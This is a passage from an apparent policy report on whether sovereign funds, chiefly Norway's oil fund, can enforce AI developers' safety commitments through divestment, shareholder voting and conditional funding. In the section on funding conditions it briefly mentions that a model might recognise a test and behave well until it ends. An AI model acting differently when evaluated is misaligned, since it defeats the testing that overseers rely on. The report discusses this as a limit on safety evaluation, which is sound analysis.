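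He was more direct with the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times republished as *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). He said the council had planned to look into technology companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet soon. He called it "obvious" that an independent body might decide to withdraw from some of the world's largest companies, which would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad, diversified investor.

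The minister feared having to sell the three companies and said so in public. At the time, the council had not finished an investigation or made a recommendation against any of them, and the bank's board could have rejected such a recommendation. The government suspended the rules before either body had decided. Perhaps it expected the board to follow the council, or perhaps it wanted to spare the board from publicly excusing Microsoft for something that had led to Caterpillar's exclusion from the fund. In either case, a large developer could conclude that the fund's owner would intervene before the fund carried out its threat against it.

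The government flatly denies that it acted to avoid upsetting the United States, but opposition politicians don't believe it. Kirsti Bergstø, who leads the Socialist Left party, said the government was accommodating President Trump and "tech oligarchs", and her colleague Ingrid Fiskaa said that fear of Trump had undoubtedly influenced those who voted for the pause. The timing supports them to some extent, as does Stoltenberg's remark that the US had publicly conveyed its concerns about the Caterpillar sale. But his worry about diversification would have been reason enough to act even if the US had never complained, so the denial could be true.

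### When the company's home state hits back

Norwegian officials now treat retaliation as a real danger. GMT8 Press reports that a panel of three experts warned in January 2026 that the fund's investments abroad could face higher taxes, regulatory interference and even confiscation. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's annual report on the fund, *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), discusses the risk that other countries will see the fund as a foreign policy tool and react accordingly.

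Norway has a lot to lose. At the end of 2025 the fund had 52.9% of its money in the United States, or about $1.2 trillion. A tariff would also fall on exporters who have nothing to do with the fund. These costs don't depend much on how many shares the fund sells. Selling the Caterpillar holding, which was worth $2.4 billion, or about an eighth of one percent of the fund, was enough to set off the protest.

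Excluding American companies doesn't always anger Washington, though. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics are all on the exclusion list for their work on nuclear weapons, and Norway kept its rules anyway. The difference is probably that the nuclear criterion applies to every maker of such weapons, whereas the Caterpillar decision was a judgement on one company's part in a war that Washington supported. Excluding an American AI developer for breaking a safety commitment would be much more like the Caterpillar case, because it would be a judgement on one company's conduct in an industry in which the US government has a strong interest.

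### What it costs to exclude one large company

When a fund spreads its money across the market, companies that rise most in value become a larger part of its portfolio. Technology made up about 32% of the Norwegian fund's shares in mid-2026, up from 20% five years earlier, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). Ten companies, most of them American technology firms such as Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, now account for more than 20% of the share portfolio. Stoltenberg says that with this much concentration, "individual decisions can have much greater consequences than in the past".

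GlobalCapital puts the combined holding in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet at $103 billion, when the fund was worth $1.9 trillion. That is an average of $34 billion each, or 14 times the holding in Caterpillar. When the fund sells, it doesn't lose this money, because it invests the proceeds in other shares. What it loses or gains is the difference between how the excluded company does afterwards and how the replacements do:

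return given up = value of the holding × (company's return − replacements' return)

Suppose the excluded company returns 25 percentage points more in a year than the shares the fund bought in its place. This assumption is high but not absurd, since the fund's technology shares returned over 25% in the first half of 2026 alone, nearly twice the return on all its shares.

| Excluded holding | Value | Share of the fund | Return given up in that year |
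|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | $2.4 billion | 0.13% | $0.6 billion |
| One of the three technology companies, on average | $34 billion | 1.8% | $8.6 billion |
| All three | $103 billion | 5.4% | $26 billion |

If the company does 25 points worse than the replacements, the fund gains the same amount. Nobody knows in advance whether the company will do better or worse, so the average cost of an exclusion is much smaller than the figures in the table, and comes mainly from some lost diversification.

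Norges Bank estimated that the fund would have earned 533 billion kroner less between 2012 and 2025 without Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, a Swedish account of the review. That is about $56 billion at the exchange rate of early 2026. Norway could have afforded the loss, since the fund earned more than four times as much in 2025 alone. Excluding a typical large company would have cost less, because these four were among the most successful in the world.

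RESOLVE is weaker than this arithmetic implies because the costs and benefits fall on different people at different times. A minister has to explain why pensioners are $8.6 billion poorer if an excluded developer has a good year, but few people will thank the minister for avoiding the shares if it has a bad one. The sale would also have little effect on the developer, since one fund's exclusion barely changes its cost of capital.

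The chance that the fund acts on a breach, *q*, therefore depends on the company. It was high for a company like Cognyte and at least moderate for Caterpillar, but it has been close to zero for Microsoft since November 2025. It also falls as a company grows, which is a problem for AI governance because a developer's share of the portfolio will probably be largest when its models are most powerful.

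A fund could limit its holding in any one company so that it would lose less by excluding that company later. But Norges Bank advised the ministry in September 2026 against caps on single companies or sectors. Its deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, told Observer that the concentration in technology is "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken". Caps would also force the fund to keep selling shares in its most successful companies, regardless of how they behaved.

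### The review of October 2026

The government appointed a nine-member committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, to propose a permanent framework. The committee delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11), on 15 October 2026. Under its proposal, the council would stay independent and go on assessing whether companies posed a risk of serious ethical breaches, but it would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would choose the response. As a general rule, it would first try to influence the company as a shareholder, and it could still exclude the company if this didn't work. The public would still learn which companies the fund had excluded and why.

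The committee's reasons included the fund's much larger size, its greater importance to Norway's welfare, and more hostile international politics. According to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*, the committee also warned that other countries may increasingly see ethical decisions as political statements and respond with countermeasures. Norges Bank's estimate of 533 billion kroner comes from the committee's discussion of the growing weight of the largest American technology companies.

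Most of the public argument has been about weapons. The committee wants to let the fund invest in nuclear weapons makers in countries that are allied with Norway and are nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stoltenberg calls it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent but can't invest in the companies behind it. The Norwegian Red Cross says such investments would signal to the world that these weapons are acceptable. The dispute matters for AI mainly because it shows a government relaxing an ethical rule when its security interests change, and AI is fast becoming a security interest.

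For RESOLVE, the new division of work matters more. Under the old system the board had to reject a recommendation if it wanted to keep a company in the fund, but under the proposal there would be no recommendation. The same institution would be responsible for the fund's returns and for choosing the sanction, and talks with a company can go on for years without anyone having to admit failure. Exclusions would probably become rarer, so the public would see fewer reasons.

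There is still a reasonable case for the change. A shareholder that sells gives up its influence, and the committee wants Norges Bank to use that influence first. Mild sanctions are also easier to carry out against large companies. The fund can vote against an Alphabet director without giving up any return, so a threat to do that is more believable than a threat to sell $34 billion of shares.

The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, calls the proposals a dramatic weakening of the fund's ethical compass. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that he will stay until the government has decided and resign if it adopts the proposals, because he doesn't want to lead an advisory group without power. Amnesty International's Norwegian branch warns that they would weaken accountability. A UN working group on business and human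 rights had already objected to the pause itself in March, saying that removing the option to sell when a company breaches international norms is incompatible with the UN's guiding principles, according to LO (2026), the Norwegian trade union confederation. Stoltenberg has assured LO that the new framework will follow those principles.

The right-wing Progress Party welcomed the committee's approach. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports its spokesman Hans Andreas Limi as saying that the fund exists to secure the welfare of future generations and isn't an instrument of foreign policy. The proposals now go out to public consultation. The finance ministry is expected to present its own version in a white paper in spring 2027, and parliament will probably vote in mid-2027. *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* (HotNews.ro)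 reports that the committee's proposal would have enough support to pass if the government adopts it.

### Politics or design

Brandtzæg defends the old model, arguing that it took the politics out of exclusions by making them consistent, predictable, thorough and open. Much of the record supports him. The system lasted 21 years and had the backing of every party in parliament as recently as 2021, and GlobalCapital says that hundreds of other investors used it as a guide. His defence suggests a more hopeful reading of the episode, in which the design was sound, an exceptional combination of a terrible war, an aggressive American president and a nervous government ended it, and a later parliament could bring it back.

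For most of those 21 years, however, the system dealt with companies the fund could drop at little cost. Its first test on the fund's largest holdings came in 2025, and the system was paused before it could be applied to them. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the implied message is that a large enough company is safe from divestment whatever it does. Arild Hermstad, who leads Norway's Greens, said much the same at the time.

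The design also contributed to its own suspension. Ministers could not stop the council from recommending against a particular company. That independence made the threat believable to a small company, but when ministers wanted to protect a few very large holdings, they could only suspend exclusions for every company, including tobacco companies. GlobalCapital argues for letting politicians make such decisions themselves. They would at least have to answer for each one, though they would be even less likely to act against a company that matters to the budget.

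Calling the failure political is therefore no defense of RESOLVE, because the owner of a state fund is always a government. Norway's parliament took less than two weeks to withdraw a threat it had maintained since 2004. Stronger rules could slow such a withdrawal, for instance by requiring a long notice period before any suspension. A fund could also publish the council's findings without selling its shares. It would keep its returns, and investors would still learn what the company had done. Washington might object to that too, but the fund would have one less reason to back down.

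## Standards and votes: what a minority shareholder can require

Norway's review committee wants the fund to press companies as a shareholder before it considers selling. The fund gives up little by doing this, but the pressure works only if the fund controls something the developer would not want to lose, a premise called REACH. A fund that keeps its shares can use its votes, its access to the board and its publicly stated opinion of the company.

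### How an expectation becomes a requirement

A shareholder with 1% of a company can't give it orders. It can publish a standard and then make it steadily more awkward for the company to fall short. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* describes how the central bank's investment arm does this for Norway's fund, under principles that Norges Bank (2015) last amended in December 2025:

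1. The fund publishes what it expects of company boards on a subject such as climate or corruption.
2. It scores companies on how much of the expected information they disclose. In 2025 the scores were 52% for climate and 36% for human rights.
3. It raises failures in meetings. It held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in 2025, and 193 meetings were at board level.
4. If the company doesn't respond, the fund can vote against directors or for other shareholders' proposals. It can also file its own, though it retreated from this in 2025, according to IPE's *NBIM backs away from filing shareholder requests, according to AGM data*.
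5. It may sell. The fund decided to sell or avoid 58 companies in 2025 because their environmental, social or governance problems threatened its returns. Such sales are ordinary investment decisions, so the suspension of ethical exclusions didn't stop them.

The fund has some evidence that talking to companies can change what they do. It pressed 59 companies to adopt net zero targets, and 17% of them (about ten) set science-based targets, a higher rate than among similar companies it hadn't approached. But ten is a small number, and the fund did the analysis itself.

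The fund has published its expectations on AI but has done much less to apply them. Its table of meeting topics for 2025 does not list AI separately, and the scores it reports cover climate, nature, human rights and corruption.

### What the fund asks of AI companies

Tangen, the fund's chief executive, and Smith Ihenacho, its head of governance, published the fund's view on responsible AI in 2023. *AI Stewardship in Motion*, a survey by the American shareholder group Majority Action, still quoted it as the fund's position in February 2026. The table compares the fund's main requests with the closest promises AI developers have made.

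| What the fund asks for | Nearest safety commitment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A board that answers for AI and has the expertise to oversee it | The board committee in the White House accord | A named person with the power to stop a release |
| An explanation of how systems were designed, trained and tested, with information for auditors and regulators | Published safety test results | Specific tests for dangerous abilities, completed before release |
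| Risk management with independent checks, and extra controls where the risks are severe | The accord's external auditor, and policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A level of danger at which the developer must delay or withhold a model, and protection of the model from theft |

The fund's requests overlap quite well with the accord, but they cover how a company is organised and don't specify what it must refrain from doing. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without clearly failing any of them. The vagueness is reasonable because the fund wrote one text for thousands of companies, most of which only use AI. It does say that companies developing AI have a particular responsibility.

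The fund could add the missing items to its expectations, but its voting guidelines would make them hard to enforce. The guidelines rule out support for shareholder proposals that appear to impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods. The fund therefore probably could not support a proposal that Meta withhold any model above a stated level of danger. For the fund to enforce safety commitments, its owner would have to change both the guidelines and the expectations.

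American public pension funds ask for less. According to Majority Action, none of the 25 largest mentions AI in its voting policy. Two smaller funds, San Francisco's and Vermont's, were the first to do so. San Francisco generally won't base a vote on how a company oversees AI unless poor oversight has caused shareholders material harm, and Vermont's policy is similar. California's teachers' fund has talked to 18 companies about AI, but the talks were about jobs. Britain's Railpen goes further and may vote against the responsible director, though only after "egregious social impact". All three voting policies provide for votes after harm has already happened, whereas a commitment to test or delay a model is meant to prevent it.

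### How the votes went

In 2025 Norway's fund voted with the board on 94% of resolutions. It supported 73 of the 316 sustainability proposals from other shareholders, down from 160 of 472 the year before, according to IPE. The fund blamed the drop on lower-quality proposals.

Shareholder proposals on AI have become more common but receive less support. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on voting, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that their average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. For the 2026 meeting results below, the support figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and *Meta AGM Results*, and the fund's votes come from its own published records.

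| Company | Proposal | Support | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on the data used to train AI | 12.2% | Against |
| Alphabet | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | For |
| Alphabet | Report on customer data and privacy | 6.0% | For |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | Against |
| Meta | Report on the data used to train AI | 10.2% | Against |
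| Meta | Assessment of how Meta uses data from AI chatbots | 6.6% | For |

The two proposals on training data did about as well as in 2025, when they got 12.3% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta. At Amazon, a request to report how AI and data centres affect the company's emissions target got 18.4%, down from 20.1%. A proposal there for an advisory council on AI and workers got 0.001%.

At Microsoft, the fund voted for a report on AI misinformation in December 2024. A year later it voted against a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks, which followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance, according to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*. In June 2026 it supported the privacy proposal at Alphabet, which Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, describes as a call for openness about the risks when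 governments use Google's cloud and AI.

If all six proposals in the table had passed, Alphabet and Meta would have had to give their shareholders some reports and change one committee's duties. None of the proposals called for a developer to test a model before release, secure it, delay it or withhold it.

The fund's vote on Alphabet's audit committee is defensible because Alphabet has a risk and compliance committee, though the vote looks inconsistent with the fund's demand for accountable boards. The Canadian investor group SHARE (2026), which filed the proposal with other investors, complained that Alphabet's board had eliminated clear accountability for AI risks. Alphabet replied that it had set up the risk and compliance committee in October 2025. That committee met once that year. Glass Lewis also suggests that audit committees may already have too much to do.

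Norges Bank Investment Management voted for all ten directors at Alphabet. At Meta it supported Mark Zuckerberg and withheld its vote only from John Elkann, because it thought he had too little time for the job. So it hasn't used director elections, where its vote carries more weight, to oppose either board over AI.

A large fund's vote could still matter if other shareholders copied it, and Norway's fund publishes how it will vote five days before each meeting. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment* says that other institutions often follow its lead. The AI votes don't show this, since at both Alphabet and Meta the training-data proposal that the fund opposed got more support than any AI proposal it backed. The proposals differed in other ways, so the fund may have had some followers, but it can't have had many.

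### Why Meta's other shareholders can't win

Meta has two classes of share. Class A shares carry one vote each and class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of class B. Meta's official filing on the May 2026 meeting, which Webull republished, lists the shares present:

1,758.0 million × 1 + 342.3 million × 10 = 5,181 million votes

Zuckerberg had 3,419 million of the votes at the meeting, or 66%. All the other shareholders there had only 34% between them. Even with full turnout, other shareholders couldn't have outvoted him, since he has 60.8% of all votes. With one vote per share, he would have had about 16% of the votes at the meeting.

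Norway's fund owns 1.2% of Meta's shares but has 0.5% of the votes. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, it has 0.05% of the equity and 0.01% of the votes, according to the newsletter Universal Asset Owners (2026). Alphabet's founders control about 53% of its votes. At Anthropic, the co-founders have 50.1% of the votes, so everyone else combined cannot outvote them.

Shares with extra votes can defeat a proposal that most other shareholders support. Railpen, a British fund, estimates in *PRE-declaration* (2026) that two proposals about Meta's share structure probably won most of the independent votes in 2025. In 2026, the proposal to give every Meta share one vote got 26.5%. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least 78% of the other votes were in favour. At Alphabet, support for equal votes was an estimated 96% excluding the ten-vote shares.

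The AI proposals would still have failed under the same correction. Without the ten-vote shares, the training-data proposal at Alphabet would have got an estimated 38% and the misinformation proposal 29%. At Meta, at least 30% of outside votes favoured the training-data report and 19% the chatbot assessment. These figures are higher than the official results and may embarrass a board, but they fall short of a majority. Amazon has no ten-vote shares, and AI proposals lose there too. Founders' control would defeat a safety proposal that most outside shareholders supported, but no safety proposal has yet had that much support.

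### What a majority would be worth

American shareholder proposals are usually requests, which a board can decline even after losing the vote. In the training-data proposal reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, shareholders ask the company to prepare a report "at reasonable cost", leaving out proprietary information. Norges Bank Investment Management argues that large votes can prompt boards to act anyway. This is plausible when directors depend on the same shareholders for re-election, but Zuckerberg, Page and Brin don't depend on them.

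Director elections have more force, but it is limited. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and a board committee then reviews the offer.

A proposal also has to reach the ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, but four of them still went to a vote. For the 2026 season, the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing most of these attempts. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that season, and Glass Lewis reports that none went to a vote.

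OpenAI is unlisted, so it has no public shareholder meeting. Its investors have only the rights they negotiated. The press and other shareholders don't see how investors use those rights, so a small shareholder loses the publicity that provides most of its influence.

### When the shareholder is a foreign state

A fund that wants more than a vote may face investment screening, in which governments review foreign investments for security risks. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment conducts these reviews, and the president can block or unwind a deal. A 2018 law lets the committee review even a small stake in certain businesses that deal in critical technology or sensitive personal data. The stake qualifies if it gives the foreign investor a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in major decisions (including decisions about releasing the technology)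 beyond voting its shares.

Whether the rules cover an AI developer depends on its technology and the data it holds. When a developer is covered, the rules apply to the rights that a safety-minded investor would want. A fund needs unpublished test results to check whether the developer is keeping a commitment, and it needs influence over when a model is released to enforce that commitment. A fund that already owns shares can also come under review if it acquires these rights later. Norway's fund can therefore vote for reports freely, but asking Meta for private access to its safety test results might prompt a US government review.

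The political climate makes this worse. Majority Action notes that President Trump ordered regulators in December 2025 to curb the influence of firms that advise shareholders on voting, which he accused of pursuing political agendas. Two months later, Norway's central bank governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said the fund faced conflicting expectations at home and abroad, according to Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* (2026). The fund usually answers that it wants good returns and doesn't micromanage companies. This protects it from accusations of meddling, but a developer can also tell from it how far the fund will go.

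The San Francisco and Vermont funds are not subject to foreign investment screening, but they are much smaller, and their voting policies apply only after shareholders have been harmed.

### The owner of the whole market

In theory, a universal owner such as Railpen or Norway's fund should press for safety even if it cares only about money. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of all the world's listed shares, according to WDEZ. If an AI developer cuts corners and its model is used to attack banks and hospitals, the fund owns part of the companies that pay for the damage. Its gain from the developer's decision is

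*a* × *G* − *b* × *H*

where *a* is the fraction of the developer it owns, *b* is the fraction it owns of every other company, *G* is what the developer gains by cutting corners, and *H* is what the other companies can expect to lose.

Suppose *G* is $10 billion and *H* is $15 billion. A fund that owns 1.5% of everything gains $150 million on the developer and loses $225 million elsewhere, so it is $75 million worse off and should vote for caution. A founder who owns 15% of the developer and nothing else gains $1.5 billion. On these numbers, the caution that safety campaigners want is in most shareholders' interests, although companies usually tell those campaigners that directors must look after shareholders' interests.

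This is probably the best case for REACH, because the fund doesn't need an ethical mandate to act on it. It can describe a demand for safety testing as protecting its returns, which is harder to call foreign policy. Railpen already treats AI as a risk to the whole economy in its voting policy.

The argument weakens once *G* includes everyone who gains, because the fund also owns the chip makers, cloud companies and customers that profit when AI develops quickly. If they gain another $8 billion from the rushed release, the fund makes a net gain of $45 million and should vote for the release. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to know which case is real.

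*H* also includes deaths, lost privacy or a corrupted election only as far as they reduce the value of listed companies. The Norwegian state would care about all of these, but it has told the fund's operator to seek the highest possible return at acceptable risk.

Another difficulty is that the finance ministry, as owner, judges the operator by comparing the fund's returns with a benchmark index of world shares. If an AI disaster took a tenth off every share price, the fund and the index would fall together, and the operator would look no worse. It would get no credit for preventing the disaster either. By contrast, a manager who avoids one badly run company does better than the index, which may be why the fund's system for detecting risk works best on single companies.

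The fund has accepted for years that climate change threatens its whole portfolio, so its climate votes are a rough test of whether it acts on such a belief. The Norwegian campaign group Future in Our Hands examined how the fund voted on 23 important climate proposals and concluded that it wasn't meeting its own ambitions, according to Reuters. Campaigners set a high bar, but the finding suggests that a fund can accept that a risk threatens its whole portfolio and still vote cautiously. Many of the 25 largest American asset managers also own a slice of nearly the whole market, but they have done less than the fund about AI. None of the 25 mentions AI in its voting policy, according to Majority Action.

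In 2023, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho drew a different conclusion from the fund's position. They wrote that a diversified, long-term investor would benefit from comprehensive regulation of AI, and they encouraged developers to cooperate with regulators. Regulation suits an owner of the whole market better than voting does, because a law binds every developer and a controlling shareholder such as Zuckerberg can't outvote it. In 2025 the fund answered 34 public consultations, which it said dealt with company reporting, governance, shareholder rights, climate and nature.

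## Funding conditions: safety terms attached to public money

A fund that offers a developer new money can require more thorough model testing in the contract, which binds the company no matter who controls the votes. A shareholder who wants the same from Meta has to persuade Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of its votes. The fund and the developer also agree on the penalty in advance, so PRICE has a better chance here than when a fund sells shares.

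### The parts of a conditional investment

A funding condition needs a duty that an outsider can check. A duty to "develop AI responsibly" is useless because nobody could prove a breach. It is much better to require the company to let an outside evaluator test the model for 30 days before release, since anyone reviewing compliance can check for a dated report.

The contract then names an inspector, who gets access to the model, the company's records and its staff, and who can report to the fund without the company's approval. The fund pays in stages so that it can withhold later payments if the report is bad. Private deals already use staged payments. Amazon's commitment to Anthropic, for example, could reach $33 billion and includes portions that depend on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Finally, the contract sets the remedy for a breach, which is for the fund to stop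 paying, demand its money back, or convert its investment into voting shares.

A simple condition might read:

> The company will not make a covered model available outside the company until an evaluator chosen by the fund has tested it for 30 days, with the same access as the company's researchers, and has certified that its dangerous abilities are below the limits in Annex A. A covered model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. If the company breaks this term, the fund will make no further payments and the company will have 90 days to repay what it has received.

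The figures are only examples. A developer that wanted to evade the condition would have several ways to do it.

| Wording | Way round it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "outside the company" | Use the model internally, with access to the internet | Cover internal use as well |
| "more than 10²⁶ computing operations" | Train a smaller model and make it more capable afterwards | Define covered models by what they can do |
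| "has tested it" | Change the model after the test | Require a new test after any significant change |
| "an evaluator chosen by the fund" | Offer the evaluator other work | Ban the evaluator from working for the developer |

Better drafting of a funding condition cannot stop a model from recognising a test and behaving well until it is over. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that this possibility is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company also says that abilities which emerge in training may go unnoticed until after release. An evaluator could therefore certify a dangerous model in good faith. Requiring an independent evaluation is still worthwhile, but the certificate is only as reliable as the testing methods behind it.

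The remedies have gaps too. Converting the fund's investment into voting shares would achieve little at Anthropic, because the co-founders would still have a majority. The fund would do better to negotiate a specific right, such as a veto over releasing an uncertified model.

### When a developer would accept

A developer that can raise money elsewhere will agree to a condition only if complying costs less than it saves by taking the fund's money. For a loan or similar investment, the rule is

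*C* < *A* × *d* × *T*

where *C* is the cost of compliance beyond what the developer would have done anyway, *A* is the amount, *d* is how much cheaper the fund's money is per year than substitute capital, and *T* is the number of years.

Suppose a fund offers a developer a five-year, $5 billion loan at 2 percentage points below the market rate. The developer saves $100 million a year, or $500 million in total. That saving is worth about $380 million today if the developer's cost of capital is 10% a year.

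Anthropic's recent growth offers a starting point for estimating the cost of delaying a major release. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026 alone, to $81 billion, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. Suppose a new model would bring in another $10 billion a year, with half left after the cost of running it.

| Delay | Profit lost | Does a saving worth $380 million cover it? |
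|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $190 million | Yes |
| One month | $420 million | Not quite |
| Three months | $1.25 billion | No |

The fund could therefore more or less afford the 30-day test, especially if the evaluator worked alongside the company's own testers. It couldn't afford a long delay after a bad result, because it would have to put in about $16.5 billion to cover three months at the same discount. These figures exclude customers who move to a rival during the delay and never return, and the lawsuits and repairs that a developer avoids by finding a fault in time.

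The fund pays for the developer's saving by giving up 2 percentage points of return a year. An operator whose mandate is to earn the highest possible return can't do this without new instructions. If the fund lends at the market rate instead, the developer saves nothing and will accept only terms that cost it nothing.

A funding term can be useful even if it requires little new from a company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If a fund required only the evaluators, *C* would be close to zero, because Anthropic has already promised to accept them. But Anthropic would then need the fund's agreement to drop that promise, a protection that its pledge to pause lacked in February 2026.

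Safety terms also determine which developers accept the money. Careful developers can comply at little extra cost, while reckless ones would have to spend more and so look for funding elsewhere. The fund may therefore pay for precautions that developers were already taking. The money still does some good if it helps careful developers grow faster, and some borderline companies may improve to qualify. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas responded to rising insurance premiums by making improvements such as new roofs. But those owners, unlike developers with other sources of funding, couldn't easily get the same cover elsewhere at the old price.

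Once the developer has the money, it has a new reason to break the condition. Suppose it does so after one year and has to repay the $5 billion. It replaces the loan at the market rate and loses the remaining interest discount, which is $400 million before adjusting for the timing of payments. If there is a 50% chance that the fund notices the breach and a 50% chance that it then acts, the expected penalty is $100 million. Repayment is therefore a mild remedy for a company that can borrow elsewhere.

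### What developers can raise without conditions

A $5 billion offer from a state fund would be small compared with the money Anthropic already has. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company received $91.6 billion from its $93.5 billion public offering and another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. That $117.6 billion was in addition to the $131.8 billion it held in September.

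Public demand was close to seven times the number of shares available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Bankers also told prospective buyers that existing backers would get priority. An investor that is difficult in one funding round has reason to worry about its allocation in the next.

The seven technology companies bought Class N shares. Anthropic issues these mostly to strategic partners, and they carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If companies that make the chips and run the data centres accepted these terms, a state fund with $5 billion would have trouble getting a say over releases.

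OpenAI is in a weaker position. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, says that OpenAI raised $11 billion in November and might add up to $9 billion. It had raised $122 billion in March, but it has more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments. A $5 billion offer would equal a quarter of the November round if that round reached $20 billion, which is enough for OpenAI to at least consider the conditions. It would still compare them with the terms from Microsoft or a Gulf fund.

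Gulf states are the most obvious source of substitute capital. Abu Dhabi's MGX, chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which manages more than $580 billion, joined three Anthropic rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, according to Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

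When MGX announced its part in the May round, it said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model), according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). But the statement sets no amount, test or deadline, and Darasha describes the purpose of the whole round in almost the same words, so MGX probably didn't negotiate it. QIA's reasons were commercial. It saw Anthropic as a leader in business AI and in writing software, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). The contracts are private and might contain safety terms, but neither fund's public reasons for investing depend on them.

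Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, but in 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked memo that the company would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the region and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. But he wanted a narrow, purely financial investment, so that outside investors wouldn't gain leverage over the company, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek account of the memo.

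The memo supports one part of the case for funding conditions, since a developer that takes money it has qualms about clearly needs money. It also shows why conditions are hard to obtain. A safety condition gives the state leverage over the developer, and Anthropic set out to take state money without giving any. It might trust a democratic government with a published safety term more than it trusts Abu Dhabi, but it has needed state money less since the listing.

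MGX holds stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it could propose the same term to all three, which an investor in only one of them couldn't do. A delay hurts a developer much less when its competitors have to wait too, so *C* would fall. But MGX has little financial reason to try. Its unconditional investment in Anthropic has gained about $20 billion, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

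### How conditions on public money fared at Intel

Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the US government pays companies to make computer chips domestically. These grants show how long a government keeps to its own conditions, although they are unrelated to AI safety.

The American chipmaker Intel signed an agreement in November 2024 for up to $7.865 billion in public money, to be paid as it met project milestones. By August 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion, so the staged payments did hold money back. But Intel lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone, and ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025) says these losses put its ability to meet the terms in doubt.

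The government then rewrote the agreement in exchange for shares in Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors that includes the full amendment, shows what happened to each term.

| Term of the 2024 agreement | From 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Milestones before each payment | Gone; Intel received the remaining $5.7 billion at once |
| A share for the government of each project's cash flow above a threshold | Gone |
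| Workforce policies | Gone, except where the law requires them |
| Regular reporting under the agreement | Gone |
| No use of the money for dividends or share buybacks | Still in force |
| Limits on expansion in certain foreign countries, and on joint research with certain foreign entities | Still in force |
| Repayment if Intel doesn't complete the projects | Still in force, with a new definition of completion |

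The new definition leaves the repayment term with almost no effect. The projects now count as complete once Intel's total eligible spending reaches $7.865 billion, the maximum award. In the same filing, Intel certified that it had already spent at least that much. On a plain reading, it met the condition on the day it signed, whether or not the factories were finished.

The surviving terms are mostly requirements of the CHIPS Act. The amendment releases Intel from its obligations "to the maximum extent permissible under Applicable Law", so officials could waive the terms they had negotiated but not those set by statute. This suggests that a parliament should write the most important safety conditions into the law that creates the fund, where neither a minister nor the operator can trade them away.

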